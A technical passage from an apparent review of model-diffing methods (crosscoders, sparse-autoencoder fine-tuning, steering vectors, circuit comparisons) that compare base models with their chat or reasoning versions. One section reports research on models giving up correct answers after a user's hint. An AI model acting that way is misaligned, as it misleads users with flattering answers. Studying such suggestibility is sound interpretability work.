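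Crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B do not show this symmetry. The crosscoder in the 2024 replication and the later L1 crosscoder from Minder and colleagues each had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues cite the replication's asymmetry as a reason to think their own result depends on particular models or training set-ups.

The asymmetry limits the number of complete swaps but not the number of context shifts. A latent may gain a new context and keep its old one, or only lose a context, and a crosscoder would represent these cases differently.

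| Contexts in the base model | Contexts in the chat model | Likely crosscoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Harmful requests | One base-only, one chat-only |
| Stories | Stories and harmful requests | One shared, one chat-only |
| Stories and harmful requests | Stories | One shared, one base-only |

Each swap needs one base-only latent and one chat-only latent, so swaps can account for at most 60 of the 225 chat-only latents in the replication and at most 1,437 of the 3,176 in the later crosscoder. The others could be old concepts with an added context, new concepts, or latents wrongly classed as chat-only. The L1 penalty probably contributes to the excess of chat-only latents, because Gemma's shorter base activations make base norms more likely to shrink to zero.

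Swaps should also produce pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, that point in nearly the same direction but fire on different texts. Researchers can search for these pairs directly. About 60% of the 109 aligned pairs in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder fit this description, or roughly 65 candidates, which is less than 5% of the base-only latents. The search would miss concepts that rotated as well as changed context, and concepts that the crosscoder split across several latents.

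## Latents that keep their direction but have a different effect

In changed use, a latent fires as before and keeps its direction, but later layers respond to it differently. Comparing activations at a single layer cannot detect this change.

Suppose someone replaces everything after layer 10 of a base model with the corresponding layers of its chat version. Given the same text, the hybrid and the base model have identical activations up to layer 10. A dictionary for that layer would give both models the same firing values and directions, although they might write quite different replies.

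Steering can detect the difference, because adding α times a direction d to an activation changes the output by about αJ(x)d, where J(x) is the Jacobian. Steering also adds the direction whether or not the latent would have fired, so it can distinguish a change in how the model uses the direction from a context shift.

| | Firing on the same texts | Effect of adding the same direction |
|---|---|---|
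| Pure context shift | Differs | Same |
| Pure changed use | Same | Differs |

In practice, J depends on the whole activation, so a latent's effect can differ between the two models because different other latents are active, even if the later layers have the same weights. If the chat model's activations are 30% longer, adding the same vector changes them proportionally less, which is a reason to steer at a range of strengths.

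### Backtracking after reasoning training

The best-known example, the backtracking direction from Ward and colleagues, involves reasoning training, not chat tuning. They had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked, often with the word "Wait". They then ran this model and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same texts. For each model, they took the average layer-10 activation shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the average across the texts. The best window was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually the start of the preceding sentence.

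The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues steered each model with each vector and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm".

| Source of the vector | Reasoning model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base activations | Backtracks more | No backtracking |
| Reasoning activations | Backtracks more, to a similar degree | No backtracking |

The most informative result is that the base-derived vector failed in the base model. Rotation can't explain this, because the vector came from the base model's own activations.

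As controls, Ward and colleagues steered the reasoning model with its average activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, and vectors for two other reasoning steps (deduction and setting up the problem). The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any control. Noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, and the text apparently stayed coherent, so some of the backtracking vector's effect may come from a general tendency to backtrack when the model's activations are disturbed.

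They also checked whether the vector simply promotes the word "wait", using the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that produces the model's word scores and skips the layers in between. The base-derived vector from layer 10 did not significantly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. The layers after 10 must therefore turn the direction into backtracking, as they would have to if tuning changed how the model uses the direction.

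The direction explains only part of the behaviour. It is present in much of the text, and backtracking sometimes happens without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals. They studied a single pair of models and describe their result as an existence proof. A difference between averages can also combine several dictionary latents, and perhaps only some of them have changed use.

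Later work on reasoning models suggests that the base model can use more than this result implies. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) modelled each chain of reasoning as switching between a few hidden states. For the same Llama pair, both models used about 4.6 states, but the chance of staying in a state from one sentence to the next was 0.82 in the reasoning model and 0.70 in the base model. Transplanting the reasoning dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems, so the base models' later layers can apparently use some of what reasoning training adds.

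### No effect, or no measured effect?

A direction that shows no effect in the base model may be unused there, or it may have an effect that the test didn't measure. Suppose the backtracking direction represents doubt about the last step. In the base model, it might make "perhaps" more likely, or a reply from a second speaker who disagrees. A count of "wait" and "hmm" would be zero in either case, and also if the later layers ignored the direction. In the first two cases, reasoning training would have changed how the model uses the direction, while in the last it would have made the model start using it. Ward and colleagues conjecture that both models use the underlying concept in different ways, but their counts don't test this.

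A broader measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without steering. For a small push, it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ α² (Jd)ᵀ F (Jd), with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where p is the list of next-token probabilities and J is the Jacobian of the token scores. This is zero only if the push leaves every probability unchanged, to a first approximation. Almost any push changes them a little, so the result needs comparing with random directions of the same length. If the doubt direction gives 0.05 and random ones also average 0.05, there is no sign that the base model uses it. If random ones average 0.01, the model probably does use it, and the tokens that become more likely will suggest what for. A result at the random level would still not rule out effects much later in the text or in contexts nobody tested.

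Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, applied this measure to seven pairs of base and chat models. For each model, Xu computed a vector for explaining by analogy, which is the average activation on prompts that ask for an analogy minus the average on prompts that ask for a literal explanation. Xu then added this vector while the model answered literal prompts. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance to the question, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. The table gives the best scores after steering.

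| Model family | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 1.36 to 1.88 | 3.52 to 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 2.57 to 3.05 | 3.14 to 3.23 |

Xu concludes that the direction exists in Gemma's base models but has no effect there, and attributes the higher scores of Qwen's base models to instruction data in their pretraining.

These scores are weak evidence of inertness. Gemma's base models scored only about 1.2 for relevance in every condition. Even with a perfect 5 for analogy and fluency, their harmonic mean would be 3 / (1/1.2 + 1/5 + 1/5), or about 2.4, well below the chat models. The scores also measure the quality of the steered answers, not the improvement from steering. Gemma 2 9B's chat version already scored 3.22 on literal prompts without steering, so most of its lead over the base model does not come from the vector.

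The KL divergence is more convincing because a model's probabilities can change even if it doesn't follow instructions. It reached 0.094 in Gemma 2 9B's chat version but no more than 0.018 in the base version. But it was only 0.004 in Qwen2.5 32B's chat version, where steering did improve the answers, so a low value doesn't mean the vector has no effect. Xu's discussion also describes the divergence in Gemma's base models as high, which contradicts the measurements.

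Xu also appears to have steered each model with its own vector. At the layer that worked best in the chat model, the cosine similarity between the base and chat vectors was 0.31 to 0.55 for Gemma and 0.23 for Llama. The difference in effect may therefore come from the vectors rather than the later layers. Swapping the vectors, as Ward and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

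### Directions that still work after chat tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made this swap with Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version. Their direction was the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. The models had to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. Four labelled examples came before each statement, so the base model only had to continue a pattern.

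The score measures how far steering moved the answer towards the opposite label, where 1 is a complete reversal. Averaged over six sets of statements, the vector derived from the base model scored 0.74 in the base model and 0.78 in the chat model, where the chat model's own vector scored 0.76. Chat tuning therefore left this effect almost unchanged. The test covers only one narrow use of the direction, and chat tuning may have given it other uses in open conversation.

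Du and colleagues also copied whole activations between the models in a test of factual knowledge. Copying from the base model to the tuned ones nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. The base model's later layers apparently can't read some of the tuned models' representations, which could be new, rotated or newly used. In mathematics, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors trained on a base model gave its chat version 55% (Qwen2.5 7B) or 74% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the gain from vectors trained on the chat version itself.

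Information can also be readable from a base model's activations when the model doesn't use it in its output. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could identify the software tool a request needed from Gemma 3 4B's base activations 75% of the time, but the model wrote the correct tool name only 3% of the time. Supplying the start of the answer format didn't help. Chat tuning may connect this existing information to the output, but the activations may also simply reflect the request's topic, since a separate text encoder given only the request identified the tool 81% of the time.

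Steering was also less effective in the base model, switching the call to a chosen tool in 27% of cases, compared with 56% in the chat version. The gap was just as large (26% and 58%) among requests where the unsteered model had named the right tool, so inability to do the task doesn't explain it. The gap isn't good evidence of changed use either, because Wu and colleagues steered at the last layer, after which only a final rescaling and the output matrix remain. A difference in the vectors themselves is a more likely explanation, since the chat models' vectors aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly with the output direction of the target tool's name.

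### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

We can also study how a model uses a direction by looking at the components that respond to it. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. These components are often attention heads, which move information between tokens.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of the idea that fine-tuning adds a thin layer of control over old abilities. Jain and colleagues trained small transformers to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could keep counting *a* and add 1. Many models seem to have learned this shortcut. Simple classifiers could still read the old count from their activations, and removing 5 to 15 neurons restored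 the old ability. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. This is a particularly clear case of changed use, because the model still computes the count of *a* but adds 1 before answering. Higher learning rates, combined with data that didn't allow the shortcut, could also change the underlying computation.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They found 72 attention heads that track which object is in which box, and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model with all other heads disabled.

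| Model | Full accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B (chat) | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B (arithmetic) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B (arithmetic) | 82% | 72% |

Chat tuning left the circuit almost unchanged, although Vicuna was also barely better at the task. To explain the arithmetic models' improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of groups of heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B as it read the same text. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised the base model to the fine-tuned model's full accuracy. The base model's remaining layers could therefore already use the better signal, so the improvement did not require a change in how they use it.

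More recent comparisons of base and chat models also find that the same heads matter. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three pairs of models false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models repeated the false answer 65% to 87% of the time and the chat models 22% to 37%, though both nearly always accepted the claim when it came in a longer, coherent passage. The base and chat models shared roughly 75% to 90% of their most important heads (a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.82). Suppressing or amplifying these heads moved the answers in the predicted direction in all 36 tests.

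Chat tuning thus seems to have changed how much these heads contribute while leaving their function the same. The heads may produce weaker signals, or later layers may respond less to those signals. Only the second would mean that the model uses the same signal differently. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studied how a number in the prompt biases a model's estimate, found that circuits transferred between base and chat versions well above chance, but not always cleanly.

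#### When the prompt format hides an existing response

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show that a base model can look unresponsive because of the prompt format. They studied models that give up a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In the chat template, four of six base models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to give up, and alignment appeared to make four models more suggestible. With plain-text prompts, this increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

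They then subtracted the average activation before supervised fine-tuning from the average after it, and added the resulting direction to Llama 3.1 8B's base model at layer 12. The base model then followed the hint on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model, while a random direction had no such effect. The base model's later layers could already turn this direction into hint-following. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have made the chat format trigger this existing response, which is closer to a context shift than to a change in how later layers use the direction. The steered model was also less accurate without hints (40%, compared with 79%), so the direction affected more than hint-following.

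Reinforcement learning may have changed the processing itself. In two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. But attention patterns depend on both a layer's input and its weights, so the swap alone doesn't show which of the two changed.

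### Testing a dictionary latent

A crosscoder can help to find changed use if researchers add a causal measurement to it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, developed one for checkpoints from pretraining. They estimate how much removing a latent would reduce a model's preference for the correct next word over a wrong one, then compare the size of this effect, IE, in two models:

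RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A score of 0.5 means that a latent has equal effects in the two models, and 1 means that it has an effect only in the second. A version of the score for three checkpoints divides a latent's total effect among them. In Pythia 1B, the shares for a latent for "man" were 52% after 1 billion training tokens, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion.

If the same score were used to compare a base and a chat model, it would mix changed use with strengthening, because removing a stronger latent also has a larger effect. Dividing the ratio of the effects by the ratio of the decoder norms would correct for this. Suppose a latent's decoder norm is 1 in the base model and 1.25 in the chat model, and its effect is 0.02 in the base model and 0.18 in the chat model. RelIE is then 0.9, and the effect is 9 times as large in the chat model. Dividing 9 by 1.25 gives 7.2,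 so each unit of the latent's contribution has 7.2 times as much effect. If the two decoder directions also have a cosine close to 1, changed use is the most likely explanation.

Because the formula uses absolute values, it does not show when a latent's effect reverses completely. A latent that favours the correct word by 0.1 in one model and the wrong word by 0.1 in the other scores 0.5, the same as a latent whose effect is unchanged, so the signed effects need reporting too.

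## Latents whose decoder direction rotates

In a crosscoder, the cosine between a latent's two decoder directions measures how far the latent has rotated. A cosine of 0.87 means an angle of about 30 degrees, and 0.7, which some studies use as a cut-off for selecting rotated latents, means about 46 degrees. Even a cosine of 0.9 allows a sizeable change, because the component of the new direction perpendicular to the old one is 44% as long as the new direction itself.

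A low cosine can still be far above chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only 1/√2304, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.2, which is an angle of 78 degrees, is about ten times larger. However, this comparison overstates the evidence that two latents share a concept, because the decoder directions of unrelated latents can overlap if both include a component common to most activations.

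### How well shared latents line up

Most shared latents have decoder directions that are nearly the same in both models. In the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the exceptions were a few thousand latents out of 1 million, whose two directions had very low or even negative correlations. The researchers suspected that the chat model uses these old concepts in a new way, but did not investigate this in depth. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports the same pattern for Gemma 2 2B, counting any latent with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller Claude base model with a version trained to be helpful, and found that the cosines between decoder directions peaked near 1 but had a broad tail reaching below zero.

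The size of that tail depends heavily on the dictionary. Minder and colleagues trained their two crosscoders on the same text and the same layer of the same Gemma models, and got very different results.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Cosine above 0.9 | 90% | 61% |
| Implied number at 0.9 or below | about 5,400 | about 24,300 |

Both columns use the same language models, so chat tuning can't explain this gap. Part of it probably arises because the L1 crosscoder splits some mismatched concepts into a base-only and a chat-only latent, while BatchTopK keeps them as shared latents with poorly aligned directions. But BatchTopK has only about 8,800 more shared latents, so even if all of those were poorly aligned, about 10,000 of its low cosines would still need another explanation.

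### What the toy model supports

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also used their artificial activations to test how a crosscoder handles rotation. They set how far each shared latent's direction differed between the two models, and larger rotations produced lower cosines between the learned decoder directions. They took this as support for their reading, "same features, used differently".

The experiment shows that a crosscoder can keep a rotated concept as one shared latent and that the learned cosine reflects the rotation. It doesn't show that every low cosine comes from a rotated concept. It also can't support describing a latent as "used differently", because the artificial models consist only of activations at one point and have no later layers that could use a latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe it as an open challenge to show that crosscoder latents reflect differences in processing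 and not just superficial differences in representation.

A concept's direction can also change between layers of a single model. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of one 18-layer model, most latents' decoder directions changed substantially from layer to layer, even where their decoder norms stayed large. The researchers suggest that the feed-forward layers move many features to a different direction without otherwise changing them. So if a chat model formed a concept one layer earlier than its base model, comparing the two models at the same layer could show a rotation. Comparing the chat direction with base directions from neighbouring layers would test for this.

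### Why a cosine can be low

The simplest explanation for a low cosine between a latent's decoder directions in the base and chat models is that chat tuning changed the direction of that concept alone. Alternatively, the whole activation space may have rotated, along with every latent's direction.

The dictionary may also have divided the same activations differently for the two models. Suppose two latents usually fire together, each with a value of 1, and both models' activations on those tokens are (1, 1). The crosscoder could learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the base model, and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) for the chat model. Each pair adds to (1, 1), so the reconstructions are equally good. But each latent has a cosine of 0.83 between its two directions, even though the models' activations are the same.

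An L1 penalty discourages this. The two base directions have a total length of 2, which would fall to 1.41 if both pointed along (1, 1). The penalty therefore pushes both latents towards the same direction in both models. BatchTopK does not penalize decoder norms, which may be another reason for its lower cosines.

Finally, one latent may now cover two concepts. Suppose a latent fires at 1 on a particular token and has the base direction (1, 0). Chat tuning keeps this concept and adds a second one, with direction (0, 1), on the same token. If the dictionary has no separate latent for the second concept, the best chat direction is (1, 1). Its cosine with the base direction is 0.71, even though the first concept's direction has not changed.

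This could help explain Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' finding that poorly aligned shared latents often fire in specific contexts and tend to be single-token. If a latent fires on only one token, it can absorb anything that chat tuning regularly adds there. Its direction should move less if it fires on many different tokens, because it would average over many different additions.

These explanations predict different results.

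| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole space turned | Fit one rotation to all activations and apply it to every base direction | Most cosines rise to nearly 1 |
| The dictionary divided its work differently | Retrain the crosscoder from new starting weights | The low cosines appear in different latents |
| One latent covers two concepts | Subtract the base direction from the chat direction | The remainder matches a second concept's direction |
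| The concept moved | Run all three tests | The low cosine remains and has no second concept behind it |

### Removing a common rotation

To test whether the whole space turned, researchers can run both models on the same text, subtract each model's average activation, and find the rotation that brings the two sets of activations closest together:

R = argmin_O Σᵢ ‖O a^base(xᵢ) − a^chat(xᵢ)‖²

Here O can be any matrix that preserves lengths and angles (an orthogonal matrix). This orthogonal Procrustes problem has an exact solution. If the matrix Σᵢ a^chat(xᵢ) a^base(xᵢ)ᵀ has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. The cosine between Rd^base and d^chat measures how much a latent rotated beyond the common rotation.

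*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) made this correction between two pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-70m, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A dictionary normally explained 91% of the variance at its own checkpoint. At the other checkpoint its explained variance was −86%, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Applying a single rotation to the activations raised this to 73%. That recovered about 90% of the loss, but left a gap of 18 percentage points that no single rotation could close.

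McCann also reports the size of the rotation, ‖R − I‖ = 16.81 in 512 dimensions, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. The average cosine between a random direction and its rotated version is

1 − ‖R − I‖² / (2 × 512) = 0.72

A rotation shared by all latents could therefore give a typical latent a cosine of about 0.72 even if nothing specific to that latent changed. This figure may be too low, because the fit is nearly arbitrary along directions where the activations barely vary.

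McCann did not compare a base model with its chat version, and most of pretraining should change a model far more than chat tuning does. Any common rotation from chat tuning usually seems to be small. Base dictionaries lost little accuracy on the chat versions of the six models that Galichin and colleagues tested, and a large rotation would probably have reduced it much more. The first Gemma 2B, where the base dictionary failed completely, would be a better place to look for a large rotation.

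*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds coherent rotations in the singular vectors of the weight matrices after post-training. Each matrix could have its own rotation, so this doesn't imply that the activations at a layer all rotated together.

A rotation R in 2,304 dimensions has about 2.65 million free parameters, so researchers who fit one to a base and chat pair should check it on text they did not use for the fit. Directions with very high variance, like the one in Qwen2.5 7B, also dominate the fit, so R could match them well and the other directions poorly.

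#### High cosines can mislead too

McCann also compared Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds. The decoder directions of dictionaries trained separately on two such models seemed to match, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. But a dictionary from one model failed on the other until McCann rotated the activations, and the rotation looked completely random.

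These results are hard to reconcile if the decoder directions represent what the models learned. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 directions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.2. The dictionaries may have started from the same random weights, with many of their latents hardly changing during training.

The same concern applies to crosscoders. Minder and colleagues gave each latent the same starting weights for both models, so every cosine between the two decoder directions began at 1. A latent that rarely fires gets little training and may stay near 1 for that reason alone. Reporting cosines separately for rare and common latents would show how much the shared starting weights affect the results.

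### Comparing directions on different text

Running the two models on different text can also lower a cosine. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 70B represents surprise (how unlikely the latest token was) and uncertainty about the next token. For each quantity, they grouped activations by level and averaged each group, which produced a curve through activation space. They did this for the base model on web text and for the chat model on its own replies.

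At matching levels of surprise or uncertainty, the two models' averages had cosines near zero in all 80 layers. The curves formed by these averages still had partly similar shapes, scoring 0.2 to 0.5 on centred kernel alignment, a measure from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation. Much of the apparent rotation came from the text rather than from chat tuning. When G. and Lindsey ran the chat model alone on two sets of conversations in the same format, one with its own replies and the other with replies from a small Qwen model, the curves were nearly as far from parallel as before.

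A crosscoder avoids this problem because both models process the same tokens. Directions computed separately for each model also need to come from the same tokens, and they can depend on where researchers read the activations.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed a direction for harmful intent in small base and chat models by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Both models received the same prompts without a chat template. The table gives the angle between the two models' directions and the share of harmful prompts that each direction flagged in the chat model when it also flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

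| Model family | Angle | Cosine | Caught with base direction | Caught with chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.95 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.96 | 82% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.78 | 75% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.29 | 18% | 75% |

The base direction still works well in three of the four families, including Llama, even though the base and chat directions there are 39 degrees apart. It fails at this strict threshold in Gemma 3, so the low cosine there reflects a real difference between the models.

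That difference may arise because chat tuning changes which of several harm directions an averaging method finds, rather than because a single direction moved. Llorente-Saguer also computed two harm directions within each chat model, one from the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt and the other from the activation at the last token. These directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, so a model can carry information about harm along several directions.

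### When directions stay stable enough to compare

A fine-tuned dictionary has the opposite problem to a crosscoder. Its directions can move just because it is trained on different kinds of tokens. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, measured this with models that accept images, which turn a picture into a series of vectors and place them before the text tokens. The researchers took dictionaries made for the underlying language models and continued training them on the image models' activations. Each pair is a language model and an image model built on it, rather than a base and a chat model, but the method is the same.

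For LLaVA-MORE, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, researchers trained versions of the dictionary on text tokens alone, on image tokens alone and on both. They then compared each version's decoder directions with the originals, layer by layer.

| Training tokens | Early layers | Deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Aligned | Aligned |
| Image only | Diverge | Realign |
| Text and images | Diverge | Realign |
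| Text and images, random starting weights | Unrelated | Unrelated |

Image vectors are quite unlike the model's usual text activations when they enter the model, so the dictionary's directions in early layers have to rotate to reconstruct them. The realignment in deeper layers suggests that the model gradually makes image representations more like text. Batra and colleagues used the text-only dictionaries for their comparisons because a latent's index was most likely to keep its meaning in those dictionaries.

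The text-only result is also some evidence against a large rotation of the whole space. The high cosines alone could mean that the directions barely moved during training, but these dictionaries also had the lowest reconstruction error. Directions this close to the old ones could not have reconstructed the new activations so well if the space had rotated far.

For chat tuning, this suggests comparing directions on ordinary text first. The special tokens in a chat template are rare or absent in pretraining, so a dictionary adapted mainly to them might shift in much the same way as the image dictionaries did.

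Retraining a dictionary adds noise even when the text is suitable. Batra and colleagues retrained dictionaries for eight layers of PaliGemma 2, an image model built on Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. Latents with the same index had an average cosine of 0.93 between the two runs, and about 16% fell below 0.9. These figures are a useful minimum for the noise in a fine-tuned dictionary, but they don't include any drift common to both runs.

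They also checked whether any latents had moved to a different index during training. For each latent in the adapted PaliGemma 2 dictionary, they found the closest direction anywhere in the original dictionary. No latent had moved. They classified 96.4% of latents as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new.

However, a latent can count as "preserved" here even if its direction has rotated noticeably. A quarter of the latents had a cosine below 0.881 with their original direction, a turn of at least 28 degrees, and most of these must still count as preserved. The check is good evidence that the indices did not get mixed up, but it can't show that each latent still represents only its old concept. A latent that had absorbed a second concept could still be closest to its own original direction, as in the example above, where the cosine was 0.71.

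## Stage-wise fine-tuning of a dictionary

Researchers who adapt a base model's dictionary to the chat model usually change both the model and the text that the activations come from. The text changes because base-model dictionaries are mostly trained on web text, while chat models mostly work with conversations. Either change can rotate a latent. Stage-wise fine-tuning, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the two changes one at a time, in both orders, so that researchers can tell which change rotated each latent.

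### How much the text matters

The text used to train a dictionary can affect it more than the choice of model does. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. One used the Pile and the other LMSYS conversations. Each explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other kind.

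The latents differed more than one would expect from these figures. When Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from a few latents of each dictionary, they needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than with one from the conversation dictionary. The most relevant latent in the conversation dictionary fires at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most relevant one in the Pile dictionary often fires at the end of an assistant's reply and has no clear link to refusal. Someone who thought the dictionaries came from two different models might conclude that only one of the models had learned to refuse.

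They also trained two dictionaries on the base model, one using conversations and one using the Pile. The base model's conversation dictionary rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction more accurately than the chat model's own Pile dictionary did.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measures how the training text affects a dictionary while keeping the model, GPT-2 small, unchanged. It counts a latent as matched if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the closest one in the other dictionary exceeds a fixed threshold.

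| Difference between the two GPT-2 dictionaries | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | about 55% |
| Text: the Pile or RedPajama (two broad collections) | 29% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories (simple children's stories) | 15% |
| Text: RedPajama or TinyStories | 6% |

These dictionaries all started from random weights. Fine-tuning an existing dictionary changes it much less, but new text still pulls on its latents.

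### Why a latent keeps its index

The four Qwen dictionaries cover every combination of model and text, but nobody can compare them latent by latent, because latent 4,017 in one need not correspond to latent 4,017 in another. Training them on the same text and model wouldn't solve this, because the latents also vary with the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that TopK dictionaries were more sensitive to the starting weights than dictionaries with an L1 penalty.

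One alternative is to train separate dictionaries and then pair their latents by similarity. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) does this across successive checkpoints of a model. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity in firing and rejects any pair that scores below 0.5. The drawback for model diffing is that a latent with a large context shift may go unmatched because it fires differently after tuning. It would then look as if one latent had disappeared and another had appeared.

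Fine-tuning avoids the need for pairing because each latent starts from its old weights. When a latent fires at f on an activation x, one step of simple gradient descent on the squared reconstruction error changes its decoder direction d to

d + 2η f (x − x̂)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and η is the learning rate. The direction moves slightly towards whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct on that token. If the latent doesn't fire, its direction stays where it is. A latent therefore adapts mainly to the tokens on which it already fires, so it tends to keep its concept. Two latents could swap places without raising the final loss, but their directions would first have to pass through positions that reconstruct the activations worse.

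The same formula explains why new text rotates latents even when the model is unchanged. Suppose a latent fires on question marks. In conversations, a question mark often ends a request to an assistant, and the dictionary may not fully reconstruct that information. Each training step then adds a little of the missing information to the latent.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to follow latents through pretraining. It starts each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's, which cuts the training steps to less than a twentieth. It also proves that, with a small enough learning rate, one training step of the language model changes its activations by less than any chosen limit ε, so a dictionary from a nearby checkpoint is a good starting point. This result is less useful for chat tuning, because after 10,000 steps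 the changes could add up to 10,000ε.

In the PaliGemma 2 dictionaries described above, no latent moved to another index. Batra and colleagues found that even between two adaptations with different seeds, only 0.44% of latents (about 72 of the 16,384 in each layer) had their closest match at a different index.

The index link can still break because some training recipes restart latents that have stopped firing, which puts an unrelated direction at an old index. Researchers should turn restarts off or record which latents restarted. According to McDougall and colleagues, adapting a base dictionary to a chat model typically doesn't require restarting many latents.

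The other problem is that reconstruction doesn't fully determine the individual directions. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* shows this for a simplified dictionary with no sparsity, whose k directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and form the columns of a matrix W. It reconstructs x as WWᵀx. If training rotates the k directions among themselves, W becomes WQ, where Q is a rotation, and

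(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The reconstruction is the same, although every latent may now carry a mixture of the old concepts. A sparsity rule removes much of this freedom, because a mixture usually needs more active latents, but some apparently remains. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that differ from seed to seed tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reproduce. During fine-tuning of the dictionary, latents in such a subspace could rotate a long way even if the language model hadn't changed.

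### The four stages and two paths

Bricken and colleagues combine two models with two datasets. The old data is the dictionary's original training text, and the new data is what the new model learned from. The table shows the equivalent of each stage in chat tuning.

| Stage | Model | Data | For chat tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Old | Old | Base model, web text |
| D (data first) | Old | New | Base model, conversations |
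| M (model first) | New | Old | Chat model, web text |
| F (final) | New | New | Chat model, conversations |

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a dictionary on the base model's activations for web text. This is stage S.
2. Continue training a copy of it on the base model's activations for conversations, which gives stage D.
3. Continue training the stage D dictionary on the chat model's activations for conversations. This completes the data-first path, S→D→F.
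4. Return to stage S and continue training another copy on the chat model's activations for web text, which gives stage M.
5. Continue training the stage M dictionary on the chat model's activations for conversations. This completes the model-first path, S→M→F.
6. For each index, compute the cosine between the latent's decoder directions at D and F, and the cosine between its directions at M and F. Keep the latents for which both cosines are below 0.7.

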